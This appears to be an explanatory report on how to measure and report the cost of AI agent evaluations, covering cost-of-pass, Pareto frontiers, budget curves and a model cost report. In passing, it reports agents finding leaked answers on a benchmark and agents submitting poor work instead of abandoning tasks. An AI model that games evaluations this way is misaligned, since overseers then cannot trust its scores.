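Suppose that three agents attempt the same 100 tasks once each, every run finishes, and the evaluator prices every token correctly.

| Agent | Cost per run | Cost per pass | Tasks solved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1 | $100 | 40 | $2.50 |
| Mid | $3 | $300 | 55 | $5.45 |
| Premium | $5 | $500 | 80 | $6.25 |

Basic is the cheapest by all three cost measures, but it solves half as many tasks as Premium, so it is the wrong choice for someone who needs most of the tasks solved.

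### Cost per run and cost per pass

Cost per pass is the average cost per run times the number of tasks, so the two measures always rank agents in the same order on the same tasks. Neither accounts for success, so an agent that quits immediately looks best on both.

Both measures also depend on the mix of tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated costs from HAL's public logs for 34 passes over 48 coding tasks. The 20 hardest tasks cost an average of $4.38 per run, compared with $2.59 for the 27 medium-difficulty tasks. Estimating the cost of a full pass from the medium-difficulty tasks alone typically gave a figure 20% too low, which confirms the concern about keeping only those tasks to save money.

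### Cost per success

Cost per success, total spending divided by the number of tasks solved, is a good measure when every solution is worth about the same and the user doesn't mind which tasks remain unsolved. It can be misleading when the number of solutions matters, because a spending cap like StopLoss can lower cost per success while making the agent much less useful.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a small open model repairing short Python functions, with 544 runs per condition. With only a 40,000-token safety limit, the model succeeded in 73.5% of runs and used 13,720 tokens per success. With a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, it succeeded in 53.5% and used 1,179 tokens per success. Measured by tokens per success, the capped agent looks almost 12 times as efficient, but its success rate is 20 percentage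 points lower.

To decide whether the cap is worthwhile, a user needs the price of the extra solutions:

cost per extra success = (spending of B − spending of A) / (successes of B − successes of A)

Without the cap, the model used about 5.1 million more tokens and succeeded 109 more times. That is about 47,000 tokens per extra success, or 40 times the capped agent's average. But at $1 per million tokens, each extra success costs less than 5 cents, which most people would pay for a bug fix. In the opening example, choosing Premium over Basic costs $10 per extra solution.

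### Cost-of-pass: paying until it works

Cost per success describes what an evaluator has already spent. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define a related measure that looks ahead: the expected cost of trying one problem until the model solves it. If an attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, the first success takes an average of 1/*R* attempts, so

cost-of-pass = *C* / *R*

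*Efficient Agents* (2025) applies the same formula to agents.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object that asking a model the same question again doesn't reliably produce a correct answer. This is a serious problem if *R* is the average success rate for a whole benchmark. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half has an average of 50%, and retrying doesn't raise it. The objection is weaker against Erol and colleagues' own definition, in which *R* is the success rate on a single problem, estimated from repeated attempts. Those attempts are independent as long as the agent doesn't read its earlier failures or start from the files they left behind, and nothing else carries over between attempts.

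The formula also leaves out the cost of checking whether an answer is correct. If checking an attempt costs *V*, the expected cost per success becomes (*C* + *V*) / *R*, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, while another costs $2 and succeeds 80% of the time. With free checking, the agents cost $1.00 and $2.50 per success. If each check takes $5 worth of an engineer's time, those figures rise to $501 and $8.75. Cost-of-pass therefore suits tasks with reliable automatic tests much better than tasks where a person has to review the work.

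Erol and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice science test. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 per question for the best real model with a human expert to fall back on. They suggest excluding such guessers, charging for failed attempts, or requiring several successes in a row.

### Averaging over tasks

A benchmark has many tasks, and there are two ways to combine them. Suppose an agent pays $1 per attempt on two tasks and succeeds 100% of the time on the first and 10% on the second. Dividing total cost by expected successes gives

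($1 + $1) / (1 + 0.1) = $1.82

while averaging the two tasks' own ratios gives

($1/1 + $1/0.1) / 2 = $5.50

The pooled cost, $1.82, is the cost per success when the agent tries each task once, and most of those successes come from the easy task. The average of ratios, $5.50, is the average cost per task if the agent keeps trying until it has solved both. The choice of measure can change which agent looks cheaper. A second agent that pays $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time on both tasks costs $4.00 by either measure, so it is more expensive than the first agent on pooled cost but cheaper on the average of ratios.

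If an agent can never solve a task, that task's cost-of-pass is infinite, and so is the average across tasks. The pooled figure stays finite because the task adds only its spending to the total and no successes. An evaluator often can't tell an impossible task from a hard one. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row 60% of the time.

Erol and colleagues avoid infinite costs by assuming that a human expert can solve any problem for a fee. For each problem, they take the cost of the cheapest option, model or human, and then average these costs across problems. With an expert who charges $8, the hard task above would cost $8 instead of $10, and the average would fall to $4.50. This method assumes that the user knows in advance which option is cheapest for each problem.

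The expert's fee can also make up most of the expected cost. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, the expected cost per problem, including the human fallback, was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini. When the researchers used Indian pay rates for the expert and kept model prices the same, the figures fell to $3.34 and $0.49.

### The Pareto frontier

Evaluators can plot both cost and score instead of combining them into one number. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by several of the researchers who later built HAL, made an early case for comparing agents this way. It argued that an agent can raise its accuracy by trying again. AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, went from near 0% accuracy with one try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A higher score alone therefore can't show that one agent is better designed than another.

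In the journal version of their paper, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared three published coding agents with very simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One baseline called a model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests. Its accuracy wasn't significantly different from the best published agent's. Two of the published agents cost over 50% more than this baseline, and the third cost over 50 times more.

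The paper plots a Pareto frontier and draws straight lines between the agents on it, because a user can choose between two agents at random. If a share *p* of tasks goes to agent A and the rest to agent B, then

average cost = *p* × cost of A + (1 − *p*) × cost of B

and the average score follows the same formula. Sending half the tasks to Basic and half to Premium costs $3 per run and solves 60% of them. Mid costs the same and solves 55%, so it is below the frontier even though neither of the other agents beats it on both cost and score. A company that can deploy only one agent can't use the mixture, and for that company Mid is still an option.

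Kapoor and colleagues use the same straight lines in HAL and add a point at zero cost and zero score, since a user can also choose to deploy nothing. This connects the frontier to the other measures. The first agent on the line from zero is the one with the lowest cost per success, and each later line shows the cost per extra success. In the example:

- If a solution is worth less than $2.50, the user should deploy nothing.
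- If it is worth between $2.50 and $10, Basic is the best choice.
- If it is worth more than $10, Premium is.

A typical HAL frontier includes less than a third of the tested models. That shortens the list of candidates, but the user still has to choose among them.

### Is the frontier real?

An agent can reach the frontier by luck. Srinivasan and Menzies made 35 comparisons between an agent and the next more expensive one on the frontiers of seven HAL benchmarks. In 27 of them, there wasn't enough data to establish that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

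Small benchmarks make this almost unavoidable. When two agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails help to tell them apart. If there are *m* such tasks and all of them favor the same agent, the exact test gives

*p* = 2 × (1/2)^*m*

which first drops below 0.05 when *m* is 6. On 48 tasks, a gap smaller than 12.5 percentage points therefore can't be significant. The most accurate agent on HAL's coding benchmark cost $170.78 per pass, and one that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 points lower. Even that gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

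The leader may still be the better agent. It solved seven more tasks, and if that gap is real, each extra solution cost about $19.50. A team that values a fixed bug at $500 might reasonably pay for the leader, or test both agents on more tasks first.

Accounting errors can also keep a competitive agent off the frontier by overstating its cost. HAL's leaderboard lists one pass at $1,789.67, but Srinivasan and Menzies calculate $180.13 from the logs, about a tenth as much. The original calculation apparently counted cached tokens twice.

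### Pricing mistakes and delay

A user who knows what a failure costs can pick a single agent from the frontier. Zellinger and Thomson add up everything the user loses on a query:

total cost = *C* + λ_L × delay + λ_E × P(error) + λ_A × P(no answer)

*C* is the model's price for the query, and each λ is what the user would pay to avoid one unit of delay, one error or one refusal to answer. If we ignore delay and refusals and price each error at $20, Basic's total is $1 + 0.6 × $20 = $13, and Premium's is $5 + 0.2 × $20 = $9. The totals tie at $10 per error, which is again the cost per extra success. If Premium also takes 30 minutes longer and the user would pay 20 cents to avoid each minute, the totals tie at $25 per error.

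Unlike cost per success, this measure can treat a refusal as cheaper than a wrong answer. Its weakness is that someone has to supply the prices. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice payouts:

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333

Multiplying the payout by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit gives roughly what a mistake costs the doctor in payouts, but the harm to the patient could be far greater. Because such estimates are rough, the researchers recommend checking which model is best across a range of prices.

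They did this for six models on 500 difficult mathematics questions. When delay cost nothing, reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than 20 cents, according to the results section, or 1 cent, according to the abstract. When delay cost up to $5 a minute, the threshold rose to about $10.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors cost much more than queries. But their queries cost 1 to 10 cents, while an agent's run can cost hundreds of dollars, so the calculation needs to be redone before the advice is applied to agents.

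### Score at every budget

All the measures so far describe agents at one spending limit, so they can't show a change in ranking like the one between agents A and B when the limit changed. In another of Nabi and colleagues' tests, on 18 tasks, the model succeeded in 63.0% of runs when the cap allowed one attempt, 70.8% when it allowed two and 82.4% when it allowed four. Someone who saw only the first figure wouldn't know that a larger budget could help so much.

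Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, define a success-cost curve that contains this information. For *N* questions,

*F*(*c*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *p*ᵢ, summed over questions with *c*ᵢ ≤ *c*

where *p*ᵢ is the share of attempts at question *i* that were correct and *c*ᵢ is their average cost. With one attempt per question, *F*(*c*) is simply the share of questions solved for *c* or less. A user can read the curve in either direction, to find the score at a given limit or the limit needed for a given score. Average spending needs a separate curve, because *F* leaves out the money spent on failures.

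The researchers compared ten ways of cutting a model's reasoning short. On mathematics and science questions with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one method matched the 82.4% accuracy of full reasoning, while another, DEER, reached 77.3%. But DEER was about twice as efficient on average across many accuracy targets. A user who needs 60% accuracy might therefore prefer DEER, but it isn't accurate enough for one who needs 80%.

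### What a curve costs to produce

The cheapest way to produce a curve is to score one long run at several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues did. Nguyen and colleagues generated and stored one full chain of reasoning per question, then had the model answer from partial versions of it. For a coding agent, the evaluator would save the files after each step and grade them later. With caps of $1, $2, $5 and $10, one long run costs at most $10 per task, while separate runs cost up to $18.

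The cost of grading can use up the savings. Even with PaperBench's cheaper judge, grading ten saved versions of an agent's work on one paper would cost $660, more than running the o1 agent on that paper.

The evaluator should grade the work as it stood at each limit, because grading the best version so far inflates the score. Nguyen and colleagues found that after a model reached a correct answer, 0.8% to 21% of its later answers were wrong, depending on the model and benchmark.

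Scoring one run at several budgets also fails if the agent adapts to its limit. An agent that knows it has 100 tool calls may use the first 20 to explore, but with only 20, it would start on an answer sooner. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that giving web-search agents more tool calls didn't alone improve their performance, but continuously showing them their remaining budget made larger budgets more useful. Evaluators need separate runs at each limit for such agents.

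Nabi and colleagues found no such benefit. Telling the model its token cap changed the share solved by −2.8 percentage points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7), compared with adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Their model had room for only about two attempts, so it had little to plan. But the irrelevant sentence itself raised the share by 7.2 points, so even a small prompt change can make an old curve inaccurate.

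### Choosing a measure

| Reader | Question | Measure to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Which agent should we use? | Cost per extra success at our own limit, or total cost with errors and delay priced in |
| Evaluator | Can we afford this test? | Cost per pass, including repeats and grading |
| Safety assessor | What could someone achieve by spending more? | Score at every budget, up to a very large one |
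| Policymaker | How fast is a capability becoming affordable? | Cost of reaching a fixed score, with dated prices |

A deployer should also check that the benchmark's procedure matches how the agent will be used. In NovelQA, for example, a model gets all the questions about a novel at once, but real users ask questions one at a time. *AI Agents That Matter* compared putting the whole novel in the prompt with retrieving only the relevant passages. Retrieval cost half as much under the benchmark's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions came separately.

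An evaluator who only wants to pick a good agent doesn't need to test every candidate on every task. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated successive halving, which tries every agent on a few tasks, drops the lower-scoring half, and spends more on the rest. For about $354, compared with $5,400 for testing everything, it chose a suitable agent about 80% of the time. "Suitable" meant affordable and not significantly less accurate than the best affordable agent, a standard that is easy to meet when so many differences are not significant. The simulation also assumed that the evaluator knew each task's cost in advance.

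A low average cost or a low score under a small cap should not reassure a safety assessor, because an attacker may be willing to pay much more. In McFadyen and colleagues' cybersecurity tests, most models were still improving at the largest budgets. Cost-of-pass is also useful because an attacker can often tell whether an attack worked. An agent that breaks into a system in 5% of attempts, at $50 per attempt, has a cost-of-pass of $1,000. The real cost would be higher if defenders noticed the failures and blocked further attempts.

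Policymakers can use cost-of-pass to follow prices over time. Erol and colleagues estimate that from May 2024 to February 2025, the part of the cost that was falling halved every 2.6 months on one set of mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on the AIME. Both sets consist of single questions, so the rates may not apply to agents. The rates are based on the cheapest way to get an answer, whether from a model or a person. That cost may matter more to a labor ministry than the price of the model alone.

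## What should a cost report contain?

A reader who has only a dollar total can't recalculate it at different prices, work out the cost per success or judge the effect of a cap. Seven projects that test agents differ widely in how much else they publish.

Five of the seven projects appeared in earlier sections. The other two are Agent Arena, where Arena measures what models cost on tasks from real users, and the company Artificial Analysis, which combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. The table draws on each project's papers, leaderboards and methodology pages, including Princeton University's *HAL*, ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* and OpenHands' announcement of its own index. A dash means these documents don't seem to give the item, though code or data files may contain it.

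| | HAL | ARC Prize | Artificial Analysis | Agent Arena | OpenHands Index | MirrorCode | BIABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of cost | Pass | Pass | Average task | User task | Average task | No dollar figure on leaderboard | Average run |
| Price date | September 24, 2025 | Retail price, no date | Current price, no date | – | – | – | "Time of the study" |
| Caching | Ignored for SWE-Agent | – | Model's typical hit rate | – | – | – | Cached rate, no surcharge for writes |
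| Token counts | Output totals, full usage in logs | – | Cached input, output | Output | In logs | – | Input and output medians |
| Caps | Vary by benchmark | $10,000 per pass | 50 to 1,000 steps on agent tasks | – | – | 10 billion tokens, 7 days | 4 hours, sometimes 2 |
| Share of runs cut off | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0% to 21% |
| Attempts per task | Mostly 1 | 1 | 1, 3 or 5 | Users' tasks differ | – | 3 | 3 |
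| Logs | Full, encrypted | Outputs and costs on public tasks, game replays | – | – | Every model call | – | – |

Only BIABench reports the share of runs that were cut off, and only HAL gives the exact date of the prices it used. That date can't apply to HAL's whole leaderboard, which now includes models released later, such as Claude Opus 4.5.

"Cost per task" can have two meanings within one organization. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the measure in June, it divided the total cost of the index by the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* also weights each evaluation by its share of the index. The current index gives 3,000 factual questions the same 15% weight as 91 long business tasks. If each question cost 1 cent and each business task cost $5, the average cost per task across these two sets would be 16 cents without weights and about $2.50 with them.

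Artificial Analysis also prices cached input using live measurements of each model's typical cache-hit rate, instead of the rate during the evaluation. This is probably a better forecast of what customers will pay, but the published cost can change without a new run.

Arena counts at most the first three tasks in a user's session. Later tasks cost more because the agent has more history to process, and users stay longer with models they like, so averaging over all tasks would make popular models look more expensive. The rule is sensible and Arena explains it, but people who work in long sessions will pay more per task than the reported figure.

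HAL's cost chart on Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page has error bars that run from the lowest to the highest result across passes. An agent with a single pass therefore has no visible bar, and a reader could mistake the least certain results for the most precise.

### A minimum report

Each item in the table prevents a specific mistake.

| Item | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
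| Token counts for each run, by type | Relying on an old total that nobody can recalculate |
| Prices and their date | Mistaking a price cut for a more efficient agent |
| Caching rule | Comparing a discounted bill with a full-price one |
| Exact model version | Treating two models with the same name as one |
| Effort setting | Attributing the effect of effort to the model |
| Scaffold and its version | Attributing the scaffold's savings to the model |
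| Provider | Missing a surcharge or a lower-precision copy of the model |
| Caps and their units | Mistaking a small budget for a cheap or weak agent |
| Number of runs with each ending | Confusing agents that give up with agents that run out of budget |
| Separate costs for solved, failed and cut-off runs | Favoring an agent that is cheap because it quits hard tasks |
| Mean, median and uncertainty | Budgeting from a typical run, or treating noise as a difference |
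| Grading and infrastructure costs | Underestimating what it costs to repeat the evaluation |

A cost report should list the model version, provider and date together. Kapoor and colleagues report that the provider Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version, R1 0528, on the day that version came out. The API name stayed the same, so an evaluator who recorded only that name couldn't tell which model had produced a result.

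An evaluator should also record the effort setting the agent actually used, since it can differ from the one requested. Pan and colleagues requested medium effort throughout BIABench. The agent Agentic-J could override the setting for individual parts of its system, so the researchers read the actual level from its debug log. CopilotJ, another agent, had no effort setting, so they added one to its requests and logged whether the service accepted it.

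#### Missing data and errors

A cost report should label missing token counts because they may not be missing at random. On BIABench, token counts are missing for all three runs in which Agentic-J or CopilotJ hit the time limit. Agentic-J's average cost of $3.01 therefore probably leaves out its two timed-out runs, which took much longer than usual. If each lasted two hours and cost as much per minute as a typical run, it cost about $11, and including both would raise the average to about $3.36.

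Other gaps are harmless, and a good description lets readers see that. *FC-SWE* (2026), which trains coding agents, is missing the logs for three of its baseline agent's attempts. The baseline averaged 8.22 million tokens per task across three repetitions of 500 tasks. Even if each missing attempt used 10 million tokens, the average would rise by 20,000 tokens, or 0.2%.

Readers also need to know how the evaluator handled errors, because the rules vary. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Epoch AI counts timeouts and full context windows as failures but excludes provider and infrastructure errors. Artificial Analysis retries a failed API call up to 30 times and doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. A report should give the number of errors and the cost of the discarded work.

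An evaluator can count the runs in which the agent gave up by providing a separate tool for giving up. On its business tasks, Artificial Analysis gives agents one tool for submitting work and another for abandoning a task they consider impossible. Some agents will still submit a poor answer instead of abandoning the task, but the evaluator can at least tell open abandonment from a wrong answer.

Grading can take thousands of model calls. In Artificial Analysis' version of GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, a judge model checks each of 1,275 criteria separately. With five attempts at every task, that makes 6,375 judge calls for each model tested, and the published cost excludes all of them.

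The grading method can also change the cost per success. On Princeton University's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard with automatic grading and 95.5% with manual grading. If both scores come from the same $87 pass, correcting the grades lowers the cost per success by nearly a fifth.

### A filled-in example

LedgerFix is an invented benchmark of 100 bugs in accounting software. This is one agent's report:

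| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version of September 15, 2026, high effort |
| Scaffold and provider | Scaffold S, version 1.4; direct access from the developer |
| Prices per million tokens, October 1, 2026 | Fresh input $4, cache writes $5, cached input $0.40, output including reasoning $20 |
| Caching | On, with token counts from the provider |
| Cap | 150 steps per run, no other limit |
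| Runs | Two at each task, 200 in total |
| Endings | 120 correct submissions, 48 wrong submissions, 12 abandoned, 20 at the cap |
| Score | 60% |
| Agent's cost | $380; $3.17 per success |
| Cost per run | Mean $1.90 (95% interval $1.57 to $2.23), median $1.35 |
| Other costs | Grading $24, virtual machines $46, five crashed and repeated runs $7 |

The agent's cost is $380, but the evaluator spent $457. The report also gives token counts, in millions, for each outcome. The last column applies the prices from December, when the provider halves all its input prices and cuts its output price to $12.

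| Outcome | Runs | Fresh input | Cache writes | Cached input | Output | October cost | December cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 120 | 1.2 | 9.6 | 132 | 2.4 | $153.60 | $81.60 |
| Failed or abandoned | 60 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 114 | 1.8 | $122.40 | $64.80 |
| Cut off | 20 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 120 | 1.6 | $104.00 | $55.20 |
| All | 200 | 3.4 | 20.8 | 366 | 5.8 | $380.00 | $201.60 |

The runs that reached the cap make up 10% of the total but 27% of the October cost. The December total is

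3.4 × $2 + 20.8 × $2.50 + 366 × $0.20 + 5.8 × $12 = $201.60

or $1.01 per run and $1.68 per success. Nobody had to run the agent again. A reader with only the $380 total would know that some prices had fallen by 50% and others by 40%, so the new cost had to be between $190 and $228, but couldn't be more precise.

Someone whose software doesn't use caching can calculate their cost from the same record. At December prices, all 390.2 million input tokens would cost $2 per million, and the total would be $850, or $4.25 per run.

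The totals aren't enough to recalculate the median or the interval. Because input and output prices fell by different percentages, costs fell less for runs with many output tokens than for runs with mostly input tokens, and the order of the runs by cost may have changed. The evaluator should publish the token counts for each run, which for LedgerFix would be a spreadsheet of 200 rows.

Repricing works here because the cap is in steps. With a dollar cap, the lower prices would also have changed where some runs stopped.

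### Shared formats and logging tools

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends that evaluators use Every Eval Ever, an existing shared file format from the EvalEval Coalition. The format has a standard set of fields, software that checks whether a file is valid, and converters for the logs of popular evaluation tools. The article argues that companies, academics and auditors often pay for overlapping evaluations because they can't reuse each other's results.

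A converter can pass on only what the original tool recorded, and the tools record different things:

- HAL uses a tool called Weave, which logs each model call with its settings and token usage and groups the calls by task.
- The OpenHands Index uses Laminar. According to OpenHands, it records tokens, time and cost for each model call, along with every tool call.
- Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, already had fields in 2025 for cache reads, cache writes and reasoning tokens. It also recorded the limits on a run and which limit, if any, ended it.

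The log descriptions for HAL and OpenHands don't mention a field that records why a run ended. A reader can often infer the reason from the last few steps, but doing so for thousands of runs is slow and error-prone. Inspect has a field that identifies capped runs, but the evaluator still has to distinguish a real submission from an agent giving up.

Before relying on any converter, an evaluator can test it on one run that reached a cap. The converted file should still contain the cached-token count, the cap and the reason for stopping.

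Summary files often omit input tokens. For DeepSWE, for example, Epoch AI exports each agent's average cost, output tokens and steps. In the LedgerFix example, output makes up only 31% of the October bill, so a reader who had only the output tokens couldn't recalculate most of the cost.

OpenHands (2026) publishes numbered snapshots of its leaderboard, so a reader can cite the exact version of a table. A model's average score in each snapshot covers only the benchmarks it has completed, so two models' averages may come from different sets of tasks. A reader should check which benchmarks each model completed before comparing their averages.

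### Obstacles to disclosure

A provider's output token count normally includes hidden reasoning, so hidden reasoning is a problem mainly when that count is missing. *FC-SWE* estimates output tokens from the number of characters the model produced, at 4.0964 characters per token. This works if the log contains everything the model wrote, but the estimate could be far too low if the provider hides the reasoning.

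Evaluators can report the cost at list prices even when their private discounts are confidential. Test Cabinet, a small benchmarking project, records both the amount charged for each run and the cost at the prices listed by the reseller OpenRouter. It uses the list-price cost for comparisons because OpenRouter can send requests for the same model to providers that charge different amounts.

An evaluator should also price tokens at API rates when the runs used a subscription, because a subscription's cost per run depends on how many runs the team makes. A $200 monthly plan costs $2 per run for a team that makes 100 runs a month, and 20 cents for a team that makes 1,000. The report should state that the runs used a subscription and give any usage limit on the plan, since reaching the limit can end a run just as a budget cap does.

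Test security justifies withholding the text of logs more than it justifies withholding the numbers. Full logs can reveal tasks and answers, and Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of agents finding leaked answers on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. Princeton encrypts HAL's logs but publishes the decryption script, so researchers can read them but automated scrapers can't. ARC Prize releases detailed results only for public tasks, which can mislead someone estimating costs because the public games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the ones used for official scores. Publishing token counts, costs and how runs ended for the secret tasks would reveal very little about their content.

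Repeats are the only item on the list that can be very expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that a study of six models on PaperBench, with three passes each, would cost more than $150,000. Repeating a random sample of tasks is cheaper. Rerunning 20 of 100 tasks adds about 20% to the bill and gives a rough estimate of how much the cost varies between repeats, though it will probably miss rare, very expensive runs.

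### If you can record only a few items

A team with little time should start with what nobody can reconstruct later. In order, that means:

1. Token counts by type for each run, from the provider.
2. The reason each run ended, and the cap.
3. The model version, effort setting, scaffold, provider and date.
4. Whether each run succeeded, in the same file as its cost.
5. The cost of grading, infrastructure and discarded runs.
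6. Repeats.

The list has no separate item for prices because readers can often find old price lists if they know the model, provider and date. It also omits averages, medians and separate costs for solved and failed runs, which anyone can calculate from the first four items. Recording those four items costs almost nothing because the data already exist while the agent is running. Repeated runs come last because they are expensive, although they matter more than the grading cost for comparing two closely matched agents.

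### Reading an incomplete report

When a report omits an item, a reader can try the most and least favorable values and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose a report gives 2 million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens per run but doesn't mention caching. At $5 per million tokens for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, the run costs $10.50 if the provider cached nothing and about $1.50 if it cached nearly all the input. The reader can't tell whether this agent is cheaper than one that costs $4 per run on the same model, but can tell that it is cheaper than one that costs $30.

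The same method works when it's unclear whether $400 is the price of one task or of a 100-task benchmark. At the prices above, $400 buys 80 million fresh input tokens, which is plausible for 100 short runs but unlikely for one.

Readers can't put useful bounds on the effect of some omissions. If a report doesn't give the share of runs that reached the spending cap, readers can check the cost of each run. Many runs with costs close to the same maximum suggest a cap. Without individual costs, the average describes only what the agent spent under that cap. If the report omits the effort setting, the result applies to an unknown configuration of the model, and readers shouldn't use it to rank the model against others.

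Readers can also ask the evaluators for token counts, since they may still have the logs. Sending a file costs much less than repeating an evaluation.
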